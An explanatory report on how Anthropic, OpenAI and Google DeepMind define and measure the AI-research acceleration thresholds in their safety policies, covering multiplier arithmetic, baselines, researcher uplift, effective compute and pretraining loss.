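# Choosing the Progress Metric and Baseline for AI Research Acceleration Thresholds

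## What a "2x" or "5x" threshold compares

An AI research acceleration threshold is a rule in an AI company's safety policy that takes effect once AI speeds up AI progress by a certain multiple. Anthropic sets the multiple at two and OpenAI sets it at five. Google DeepMind once gave two as an example and now gives no number. Each rule compares two speeds, so nobody can apply it without knowing what the company is measuring and which earlier speed it uses for comparison.

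Companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in 2023. Each developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it intends to have ready by the time a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that automated AI research was among the most common dangers they covered, along with help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks.

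Faster research could cause harm indirectly, if safeguards and oversight fall behind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI itself, could emerge too quickly for the company's current oversight to identify and mitigate them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that AI research alone could speed up AI so much that every other threat on the company's list develops very quickly. The companies are also working towards the acceleration they are monitoring. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, together with finding ways for people to stay involved in the process.

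The companies' policies call for substantial safety measures once they judge that they have crossed their thresholds. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its highest standard. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends stronger security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), plus a written safety case before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activities and to publish risk reports that outside experts review. It recommends further measures for the industry as a whole but does not promise to adopt them unilaterally.

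### The multiplier and its arithmetic

The "2x" or "5x" is an acceleration multiplier:

acceleration multiplier = current rate of progress ÷ baseline rate

The baseline rate is the rate of progress that counts as 1x. The multiplier is 2 if AI now makes as much progress in one year as it would in two years at the baseline rate.

The division is easy to get wrong because AI progress usually compounds. Developers describe training with three times the computing power one year, then multiplying again from that new level the next. Researchers therefore tend to treat progress as exponential and compare rates on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications take up equal distances.

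Anthropic works through an example in a footnote to its policy. Suppose that in a normal year the compute for training (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) grows 3x, and that algorithms become 3x more efficient. Together these make a 9x gain. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two baseline years' worth of progress in one year. The first of those years multiplies the starting level by 9 and the second multiplies the result by 9 again, so the doubled year brings 9 × 9 = 81x. It does not bring 18x. In logarithms:

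multiplier = log(81) ÷ log(9) = 2

If normal progress is 9x per year, an 18x year contains about sixteen months of normal progress, because log(18) divided by log(9) is about 1.32. An evaluator who set the 2x threshold at 18x would announce a doubling when progress had sped up by only about a third. The correct threshold is 81x, or two years of normal progress in one. The opposite error is to divide 81 by 9 and report a ninefold acceleration. The gap between multiplying the baseline and compounding it grows quickly at higher thresholds. A 5x acceleration means 9^5, or 59,049x in a year, while five times 9 is only 45.

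Expressing the threshold in clock time gives the same answer and is harder to misread. At 2x, a normal year's progress takes six months, and at 5x it takes a little over ten weeks. OpenAI defines its threshold this way, as a step between models taking one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Its example of "just 4 weeks" implies a baseline of about twenty weeks. Doubling times work the same way. If a measure of ability normally doubles every six months, it grows 4x in a year. At twice the rate, it doubles every three months and grows 16x in a year, which is 4 squared.

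Some metrics need no logarithm. If a test score normally rises by 15 points a year, then a year in which it rises by 30 is a 2x year, since 30 divided by 15 is 2. So before computing anything, an evaluator has to check whether normal progress on the chosen metric adds a fixed amount each year or multiplies by a fixed factor.

The multiplier also determines how much progress happens while a company waits to confirm a speedup. Six months at 2x contain one year of baseline progress, and six months at 5x contain two and a half years. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that about three years' worth of progress could pass before OpenAI's 5x threshold takes effect, because the speedup must last several months. This estimate is sound if "several months" means about seven, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

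### What people measure

Five terms for AI progress recur in the policies and in the debate about them.

- Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance.
- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, as in Anthropic's 3 × 3 = 9.
- A capability index is one score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.
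- The task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.
- A model generation is the step from one flagship model to its successor, for which OpenAI's example is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3.

Effective compute measures what developers put into a model, while an index or a task horizon measures what the finished model can do. There is no fixed way to convert one into the other, so nine times the effective compute might add many points to an index or only a few.

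Test results also have to be converted before they give a rate of progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. This increase shows progress, but it can't be read as a multiplier, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and must level off however fast the models improve. The task horizon avoids this ceiling by fixing the success rate and measuring the length of tasks that models can complete at that rate.

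### Five choices behind the number

Anyone who writes or applies a threshold has to decide what must speed up, which metric measures it, which earlier rate is the baseline, how much of the speedup must be due to AI, and how long it must last. The published policies specify only some of these.

A "2x" or "5x" threshold could refer to the productivity of researchers, progress in algorithms or progress in the capabilities of the resulting models. These can speed up by different amounts. If AI lets every engineer write code twice as fast, but experiments still wait for the same chips, the models need not improve twice as fast. Anthropic's February 2026 policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this might refer to the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy updates that it meant the rate of progress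 in aggregate AI capabilities.

The metric is a separate question, because the term "aggregate capabilities" doesn't specify how to measure them. Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities, but the worked example beside it uses effective compute. The two would agree only if doubling the growth rate of effective compute also doubled the rate at which capabilities improve. OpenAI counts model generations, but its critics object that it has never defined a "generational improvement" in a way outsiders could check.

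The same evidence can meet a threshold under one baseline and miss it under another. Suppose that progress ran at 9x a year, then at 27x, and now runs at 81x. The multiplier is 2 against the 9x years but only about 1.33 against the 27x years. A fixed baseline, taken from named past years and never updated, keeps the old 9x in the comparison. A rolling baseline moves forward with time, so a steady build-up of speed may never register as a doubling. Anthropic uses a no-AI baseline, an estimate of how fast progress would be if AI were not contributing significantly to the research, which nobody can observe directly once AI is doing much of the work.

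Progress can also speed up because a company bought more chips or hired more people, and a threshold about AI research should not count that. All three companies include a causal condition, but they word it differently. OpenAI requires that the model itself be "causing" the faster improvement. Google asks whether a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in substantially faster progress. Anthropic requires only that it be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to factors such as headcount and compute, in a way that makes still greater acceleration likely. This lower standard of proof is the cautious choice for a safety policy, because the company cannot escape the threshold merely by pointing out that the cause is unproven.

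Duration matters because models are released at irregular intervals, and two strong releases in one quarter can look like a lasting speedup when only their timing coincided. OpenAI wants the pace to be sustainable "for several months". Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "at least three model generations" to define the baseline. The faster pace has to beat the fastest rate that held over at least that many generations without significant AI help. Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the speedup itself, and it counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Google gives no duration.

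### The three thresholds in December 2026

Companies revise these documents often, so a quotation from an old version can mislead. Anthropic's current text is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is still version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but no third version had appeared by early December. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI was still judging its new model Astra under version 2.

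Google's wording of its threshold has become less specific. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The September 2025 edition replaced the multiplier and the years with "historical rates", and version 3.1 (April 2026) keeps that wording. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google applied the test in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. The framework gives outsiders no number against which to check that finding.

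Each company has an automation threshold as well as a speed test. Anthropic's is models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's is a superhuman research-scientist agent. Google's is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A company could therefore cross its automation threshold before anyone had measured a speedup. The table covers only the speed tests.

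| Company and version | Multiplier | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | 2x | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate seen, without significant AI contributions to AI research |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | 5x | Time needed for one model generation, such as o1 to o3 | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None given ("substantially accelerating") | "AI progress", with no metric named | "Historical rates", with no years named |

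## What has to speed up: researchers, algorithms or capabilities

The claim that AI makes AI research "twice as fast" can refer to researchers, algorithms or capabilities. The measure for researchers is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a human researcher's effective output.

Researchers need experiments as well as ideas to improve algorithms, and companies need compute as well as algorithms to improve models. Doubling researchers' output therefore speeds up capability progress by much less than a factor of two. So if AI help alone has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have far more than doubled researchers' output.

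In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading of its February 2026 wording. It explained in a footnote, which version 3.4 keeps, that productivity and the rate of progress are different, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Anthropic says on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

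A threshold based on productivity would have needed a further definition. Ryan Greenblatt, writing in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, listed four things that people mean by an uplift of, say, 4x:

- Serial labour acceleration: employees with AI get as much done as they would without it if they did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.
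- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is worth as much as a workforce four times the size with the same mix of skills.
- Current work acceleration: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- Fraction of work done by AI: for example, AI writes three quarters of the code.

Serial acceleration is the most demanding of these. A company of a thousand people who work ten times as fast will outpace one with ten thousand people working at normal speed, because the larger company has more people to coordinate. The uplift figures in the rest of this debate mostly refer to serial acceleration, but survey respondents may have any of the four in mind.

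### How much faster algorithms must improve

Suppose that growth in training compute contributes *c* to a normal year's progress and better algorithms contribute *s*, both in logarithms, so that they add up. Normal progress is then *c* + *s*, and double the normal rate is 2*c* + 2*s*. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes only *c*. Algorithms have to supply the remaining *c* + 2*s*. Dividing that by their normal contribution gives:

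required speedup in algorithmic progress = (*c* + 2*s*) ÷ *s* = 2 + *c*/*s*

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each bring a 3x gain per year. That makes *c*/*s* equal to 1, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. They would then bring three normal years of gains in one year, or 3 × 3 × 3 = 27x. With the usual 3x from compute, the total would be 81x, which equals two normal years of combined progress (9 × 9). If algorithmic progress only doubled, to 9x a year, the total would be 27x and the acceleration multiplier would be 1.5.

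The algorithmic speedup needed to double the pace of capabilities progress rises with the share of past progress that came from compute. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. The ratio of compute's contribution to that of algorithms, *c*/*s*, is then one half, and the required speedup is 2.5x. If compute had contributed twice as much as algorithms, the required speedup would be 4x. A fivefold acceleration of capabilities requires an algorithmic speedup of 5 + 4*c*/*s*, which is 9x when the two contributions are equal.

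This assumes that the company doesn't also expand its training runs faster than before. If training compute grew 9x in a year instead of 3x, algorithms would have to improve only 9x, twice their normal pace, to reach the 81x total. Capabilities would still advance twice as fast, but much of the speedup would come from the extra chips. An evaluator therefore has to check the compute budget before using a measured doubling to infer how much AI helped the researchers.

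### How much faster researchers must work

Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of changes and testing them, and the tests use compute too. A common way to combine these inputs is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = (researcher labour)^*a* × (experiment compute)^(1 − *a*)

Each quantity is a multiple of its normal value, and the exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Doubling only labour helps less. With *a* = 0.5, it multiplies the speed by the square root of 2, or about 1.4, and doubling the speed takes four times the labour.

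In November, Ajeya Cotra (2026) used this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to work backwards from a doubling of capability progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found roughly that doubling at the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She estimated that algorithms would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches the formula above for *c*/*s* between one half and 1. She widened the range to 2–3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, which makes the required uplift the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4–9x.

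The assumption that labour and experiments are equally important is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Redwood Research prefers an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiments, but considers 0.7 for either one and 0.3 for the other somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to each case and shows the researcher uplift needed to double capability progress.

| Exponents (labour, experiments) | Uplift if algorithms must go 2.5x as fast | Uplift if algorithms must go 3x as fast |
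|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 21x | 39x |

With Redwood's preferred numbers, an uplift of 2x speeds up algorithms by almost 1.5x and capabilities by only about 1.3x. Anthropic would therefore have crossed its threshold at an uplift of 2x if its February wording refers to productivity, but would need an uplift of 5.3x if the wording refers to capabilities.

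### If experiments are the tighter limit

The bottom row of the table describes a company whose researchers have more ideas than they can test. Anthropic seems to have a similar situation in mind in its April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff had told the company in a survey that the model raised their productivity about fourfold on average. Anthropic concluded that overall progress was still less than twice as fast, because promising ideas have to be tested at scale, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times more uplift, which implies about 40x. The company did not publish the calculation, but 40x is close to what the formula gives when labour has an exponent of 0.3 and algorithms must improve three times as fast.

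Redwood Research was very sceptical of Anthropic's 40x estimate and expected a productivity uplift of about 5x to be enough to double progress. It also said Anthropic might not have meant uplift in any precise sense, only that progress might double once staff reported around 40x in a survey that mostly captured impressions. In that case, the two estimates do not conflict. But if Anthropic did mean actual uplift, its researchers could reach nearly eight times the uplift Redwood thinks necessary and the company could still judge itself below the threshold.

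A Cobb-Douglas function may even be too optimistic about research with scarce experiments, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for them. The more general constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function adds a parameter for how easily one input can replace the other. If labour and experiments are equally important but replace each other half as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas case, a 10x uplift would speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.8x, and even infinitely fast researchers could only double it. On Redwood's split, algorithmic progress must be at least 2.5x as fast for capabilities progress to double in speed, so no amount of AI help to researchers would reach the threshold without more compute. Redwood thinks that research is closer to the Cobb-Douglas case, at least for increases of less than about 30x.

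Companies can also relieve the shortage by buying more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift. If experiment compute triples along with labour, a 3x uplift triples algorithmic progress, which would take a 9x uplift without the extra compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such purchases reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. Cotra's range would then also be too high for Anthropic, because she assumed that compute grew no faster than before.

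### Why the estimate rises to 10x

The 4–9x range is what it would take to double the pace of capability progress when the acceleration begins. Cotra argues that holding the new pace takes more, because improvements in algorithms get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Companies normally make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which keeps progress steady.

When algorithms improve three times as fast, researchers also use up the easy discoveries three times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort normally has to grow by 10% a quarter to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. At triple speed it has to grow by about 33% a quarter, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33. Hiring and chip purchases on the old trend supply 10% growth, so the factor by which AI multiplies that effort has to grow by about 21% a quarter (1.33 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.21). If that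 factor stops growing, progress slows again.

By November, Anthropic had been moving at the faster pace for some months, so Cotra put the current uplift at perhaps 10x, though she was very uncertain and thought substantially more or less was plausible. A 10x uplift in this sense is much more than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day outside, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

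She also noted that the 10x fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. The agreement is weak support, because staff reports have their own problems and her estimate depends heavily on the exponent used for labour. An exponent of 0.3 would have given a starting range of 10–39x, and 0.7 would have given about 2.7–4.8x, before any allowance for diminishing returns.

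### Estimating uplift from merged code

One can also start from what researchers produce and work forwards. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (merging is the step that adds finished code to a shared project). In July, Thomas Kwa of METR examined what this implies and concluded that coding agents alone had probably raised researcher uplift above 2x.

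Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa used another Cobb-Douglas function, with code and all other work as the inputs. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. If AI also sped up the other half by 1.3x, the uplift would be about 3.2x.

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x even if code can replace other work more or less easily than this formula assumes. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. If it replaces other work well, researchers will spend most of their day coding, and a speedup of about 5x is enough. The estimate falls to 2.33–2.66x if AI speeds up important code less than routine code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

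A more serious problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2023. AI can take more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough middle value, reduces it to about 4.4x and the uplift to 1.84–2.08x, around the 2x mark. Researchers also now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. Some people may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of two, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

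Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepted that a 2x uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than to 8x. By Kwa's formula, that would be an uplift of about 1.6x. Internal data on code quality could settle much of this disagreement, but Anthropic has not published any.

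Even an uplift of 2.83x would have left Anthropic below its threshold. Kwa used Redwood's exponents to convert that uplift to a 1.77x speedup in research and development, and suggested that the company would reach its threshold at an uplift of about 3.5x. This conversion covers only algorithmic progress. If a third of capability progress comes from growth in training compute, and that growth has not accelerated, the 1.77x speedup becomes about 1.5x for capabilities, and the required uplift rises to 5.3x.

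That leaves a large gap between Kwa's 2.5x in July and Cotra's 10x in November. Part of it may be real, since the models improved in the meantime and Kwa counted only coding agents. But uplift would have had to quadruple within months to explain all of it. It is at least as likely that Cotra's calculation attributes to AI some progress that came from extra experiment compute, or that labour has a larger exponent than she assumed.

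### Why self-reported speedups mislead

Asking researchers how much AI helps them would avoid most of these assumptions. The best-known reason to be cautious about such self-reports is METR's trial in early 2025, which gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Kwa recounts that the developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

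The trial involved models that are now long outdated, and AI no longer slows such developers down. METR found in its follow-up study, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), that newer models speed developers up materially. It also found that its method had stopped working well. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. The raw data therefore probably understated the speedup. Many developers had also begun to run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time they spent on each task no longer reflected how much they got done.

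The early trial still shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect while doing familiar work. That doesn't justify discounting every later survey by the same amount. Kwa attributes part of the 2025 error to developers' inexperience with AI tools, which would not apply to staff at Anthropic. Their answers could be too high for other reasons. For example, someone who uses AI to build in an hour what would have taken a week by hand may report an enormous speedup, even though the result was not worth a week's work and nobody would have built it without AI.

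Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake about discoveries. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions appeared to be real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

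METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Redwood Research still considers surveys one of the best available ways to measure uplift inside a company, particularly for models that outsiders cannot use. In April it guessed that Anthropic's serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x, while the staff survey gave 4x. It suspected that employees who had thought carefully about the question would answer closer to 1.5x. It recommended that companies publish the exact questions and how long respondents spent on them. It was most interested in answers from employees who understand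 the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. Ideally, it wanted an outside organisation to run the surveys in a standard form across AI companies.

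## Measuring progress in effective compute and algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It measures what developers put into a model, whereas staff surveys and counts of merged code are evidence about the developers themselves. Anthropic based its 2025 acceleration threshold on effective compute.

### How to estimate effective compute

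An evaluator starts with training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers commonly approximate it as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP.

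The evaluator then works out how much compute older methods would have needed for the same result. To provide a scaling curve for this, the company trains a series of increasingly large models with the old methods, plots their performance against compute and extends the line. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On the 2025 curve, matching the 2026 model would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain in algorithmic efficiency is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x.

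Multiplying the two factors gives the growth in effective compute. Training compute grew 3x and efficiency 3.3x, so effective compute grew 10x. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP, which is also 10x the 10^25 FLOP that the old model used.

Only the 3x comes directly from the company's records. The 3.3x is an extrapolation, because nobody in this example has trained a model on 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods. The 3.3x figure also depends on how the company measures performance, since a new method may help more with code than with general text.

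### Anthropic's 1,000x threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) made "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" a separate threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines this threshold in terms of the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. A model would cross it if it could cause that compute to grow as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024, a 2x multiplier on a fixed baseline. Anthropic would count both observed and projected growth.

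Anthropic estimated the baseline by multiplying three yearly growth rates:

- Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2x a year, according to Epoch AI.
- The algorithmic efficiency of language models improved 2.8x a year, also according to Epoch AI.
- Post-training enhancements added a further 3x a year. These are improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software that lets a model act as an agent. The figure was Anthropic's own informal estimate.

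Anthropic rounded the product, 35.28, to "around 35x per year". Two years at that rate give 35 × 35 = 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded down to about 1,000x. This makes the threshold slightly easier to reach, since 1,000x takes about 1.94 years at the baseline rate.

On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 40% of the baseline, algorithms for 29%, and post-training, which was estimated only informally, for 31%. If post-training had really added 2x a year, the baseline would have been about 24x and the threshold about 550x. At 4x a year, the threshold would have been about 2,200x.

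A company could hardly have crossed this threshold by adding chips alone. With algorithms and post-training improving at their usual pace, training compute would have had to grow about 150x in a year. If training compute had kept to its 4.2x trend, algorithms and post-training would have needed a combined gain of nearly 300x rather than their usual 8.4x, which is about 2.7 times their usual speed on a log scale.

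Anthropic has since replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with a no-AI baseline. Effective compute now appears in its policy only in the worked example, which has no separate factor for post-training.

### Why use effective compute at all

Effective compute has a unit and, unlike a success rate, no upper limit. "1,000x in a year" means that the old methods would have needed a thousand times the compute to get the same results. A company can log the operations in each training run and project next year's operations from the chips it has ordered.

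The calculation also separates the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms, since the first factor shows how much of a speedup came from larger runs. Counting raw compute alone would miss the algorithmic gains. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the current acceleration.

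Effective compute can also be measured early. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A 4x increase over the last fully tested model would trigger a new round of full testing. A company that sped up would reach each 4x increase sooner and so would test more often under the same rule.

Outsiders are less able to measure this progress. The 2025 threshold referred to the world's most capable model, so Anthropic might have needed a competitor's training compute and scaling curves, which developers seldom publish.

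### How well anyone knows algorithmic efficiency

An efficiency gain of 2.8x a year means the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Epoch AI's interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 months (a gain of 6.3x a year) to 14.3 months (1.8x a year).

Putting those two values into Anthropic's calculation gives a baseline of 23x to 80x a year. Doubling that rate of progress would mean growth of about 500x to 6,400x a year. A year of 1,000x growth could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 times the baseline rate.

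Some of this error cancels out if the evaluator measures the baseline and the current year in the same way. For example, a method that always overstates the logarithm of yearly progress by a fifth doesn't change the ratio between the two rates. But the ratio will be wrong if the error changes between the two periods. Davidson mentions rumours of efficiency gains of 10x a year inside AI companies. Compared with Epoch's 2.8x, that would make algorithmic progress 2.2 times as fast as before, in logarithms, but only if the companies measure efficiency as Epoch did, and Davidson can only guess at their method.

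Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of the gain in training efficiency came from better data and how much from better models. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12.0x more efficient, and better models contributed another 3.7x. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. This is close to the slow end of Epoch's interval.

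These runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the 10^25 in Davidson's example, and Patel and Han doubt that the split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think the main value of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the limits of the hardware. An efficiency figure measured on small runs leaves out this benefit.

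Davidson is concerned about methods that work better the more compute they get. In one of his hypothetical examples, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If a company discovers such a method and measures the gain only after enlarging its training runs, it will credit the algorithm with improvement that came from the extra chips.

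The remedy is to train a model with the new methods on the old amount of compute. Suppose that the 2026 methods, given only 10^25 FLOP, produce a model that the 2025 methods could match with 2.5 × 10^25. The efficiency gain is then 2.5x, down from 3.3x. Multiplying it by the 3x growth in training compute gives 7.5x, although effective compute still grew 10x. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the new methods are used in the larger run. How this factor is assigned doesn't affect a threshold on total effective compute, but it matters a good deal for deciding how much of a speedup to attribute to research. Davidson expects the distortion to be small in practice, guessing that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much.

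### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools

Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, but much of the progress since 2024 came after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models learn through this training to work through a problem at length before they answer. Agents also use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

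These gains are hard to express as a multiple of pretraining compute. Doing so requires estimating how large a model trained with the old methods would have to be to match the new one, and on a long task that requires tools, it might not match the new one at any realistic size. Results also depend on how much the model writes while it works on a problem, which does not count as training compute.

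In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and similar techniques. It measured them in calendar time to schedule its tests, with a new round due after six months' worth had accumulated. Calendar time doesn't capture acceleration, because six months of post-training research count the same whether researchers found one improvement or twenty. The baseline estimate of 3x a year has a related weakness. It covers a period that ended in early 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so it reflects a time when post-training contributed less.

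AI capabilities can improve substantially outside pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

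Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate pretraining progress at the leading companies from indirect evidence. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt pretraining loss as a common metric and base shared safety standards on it.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, "chocolate". It does the same for every token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. A loss of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 40%.

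overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. METR examined the record two days after OpenAI released it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, had the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast.

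Loss is an attractive metric because a company can compute it for every pretrained model on the same text, without human graders or a benchmark that models eventually saturate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), presents the company's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

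Measurement choices can distort these comparisons. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the same model can get a different loss with a different tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend in the curve.

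One complaint was that OpenAI tests on code, and that newer models train on more of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. Losses on the three correlated strongly, and the choice of text did not change Ivanov's main finding. This makes the complaint less worrying, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's own models.

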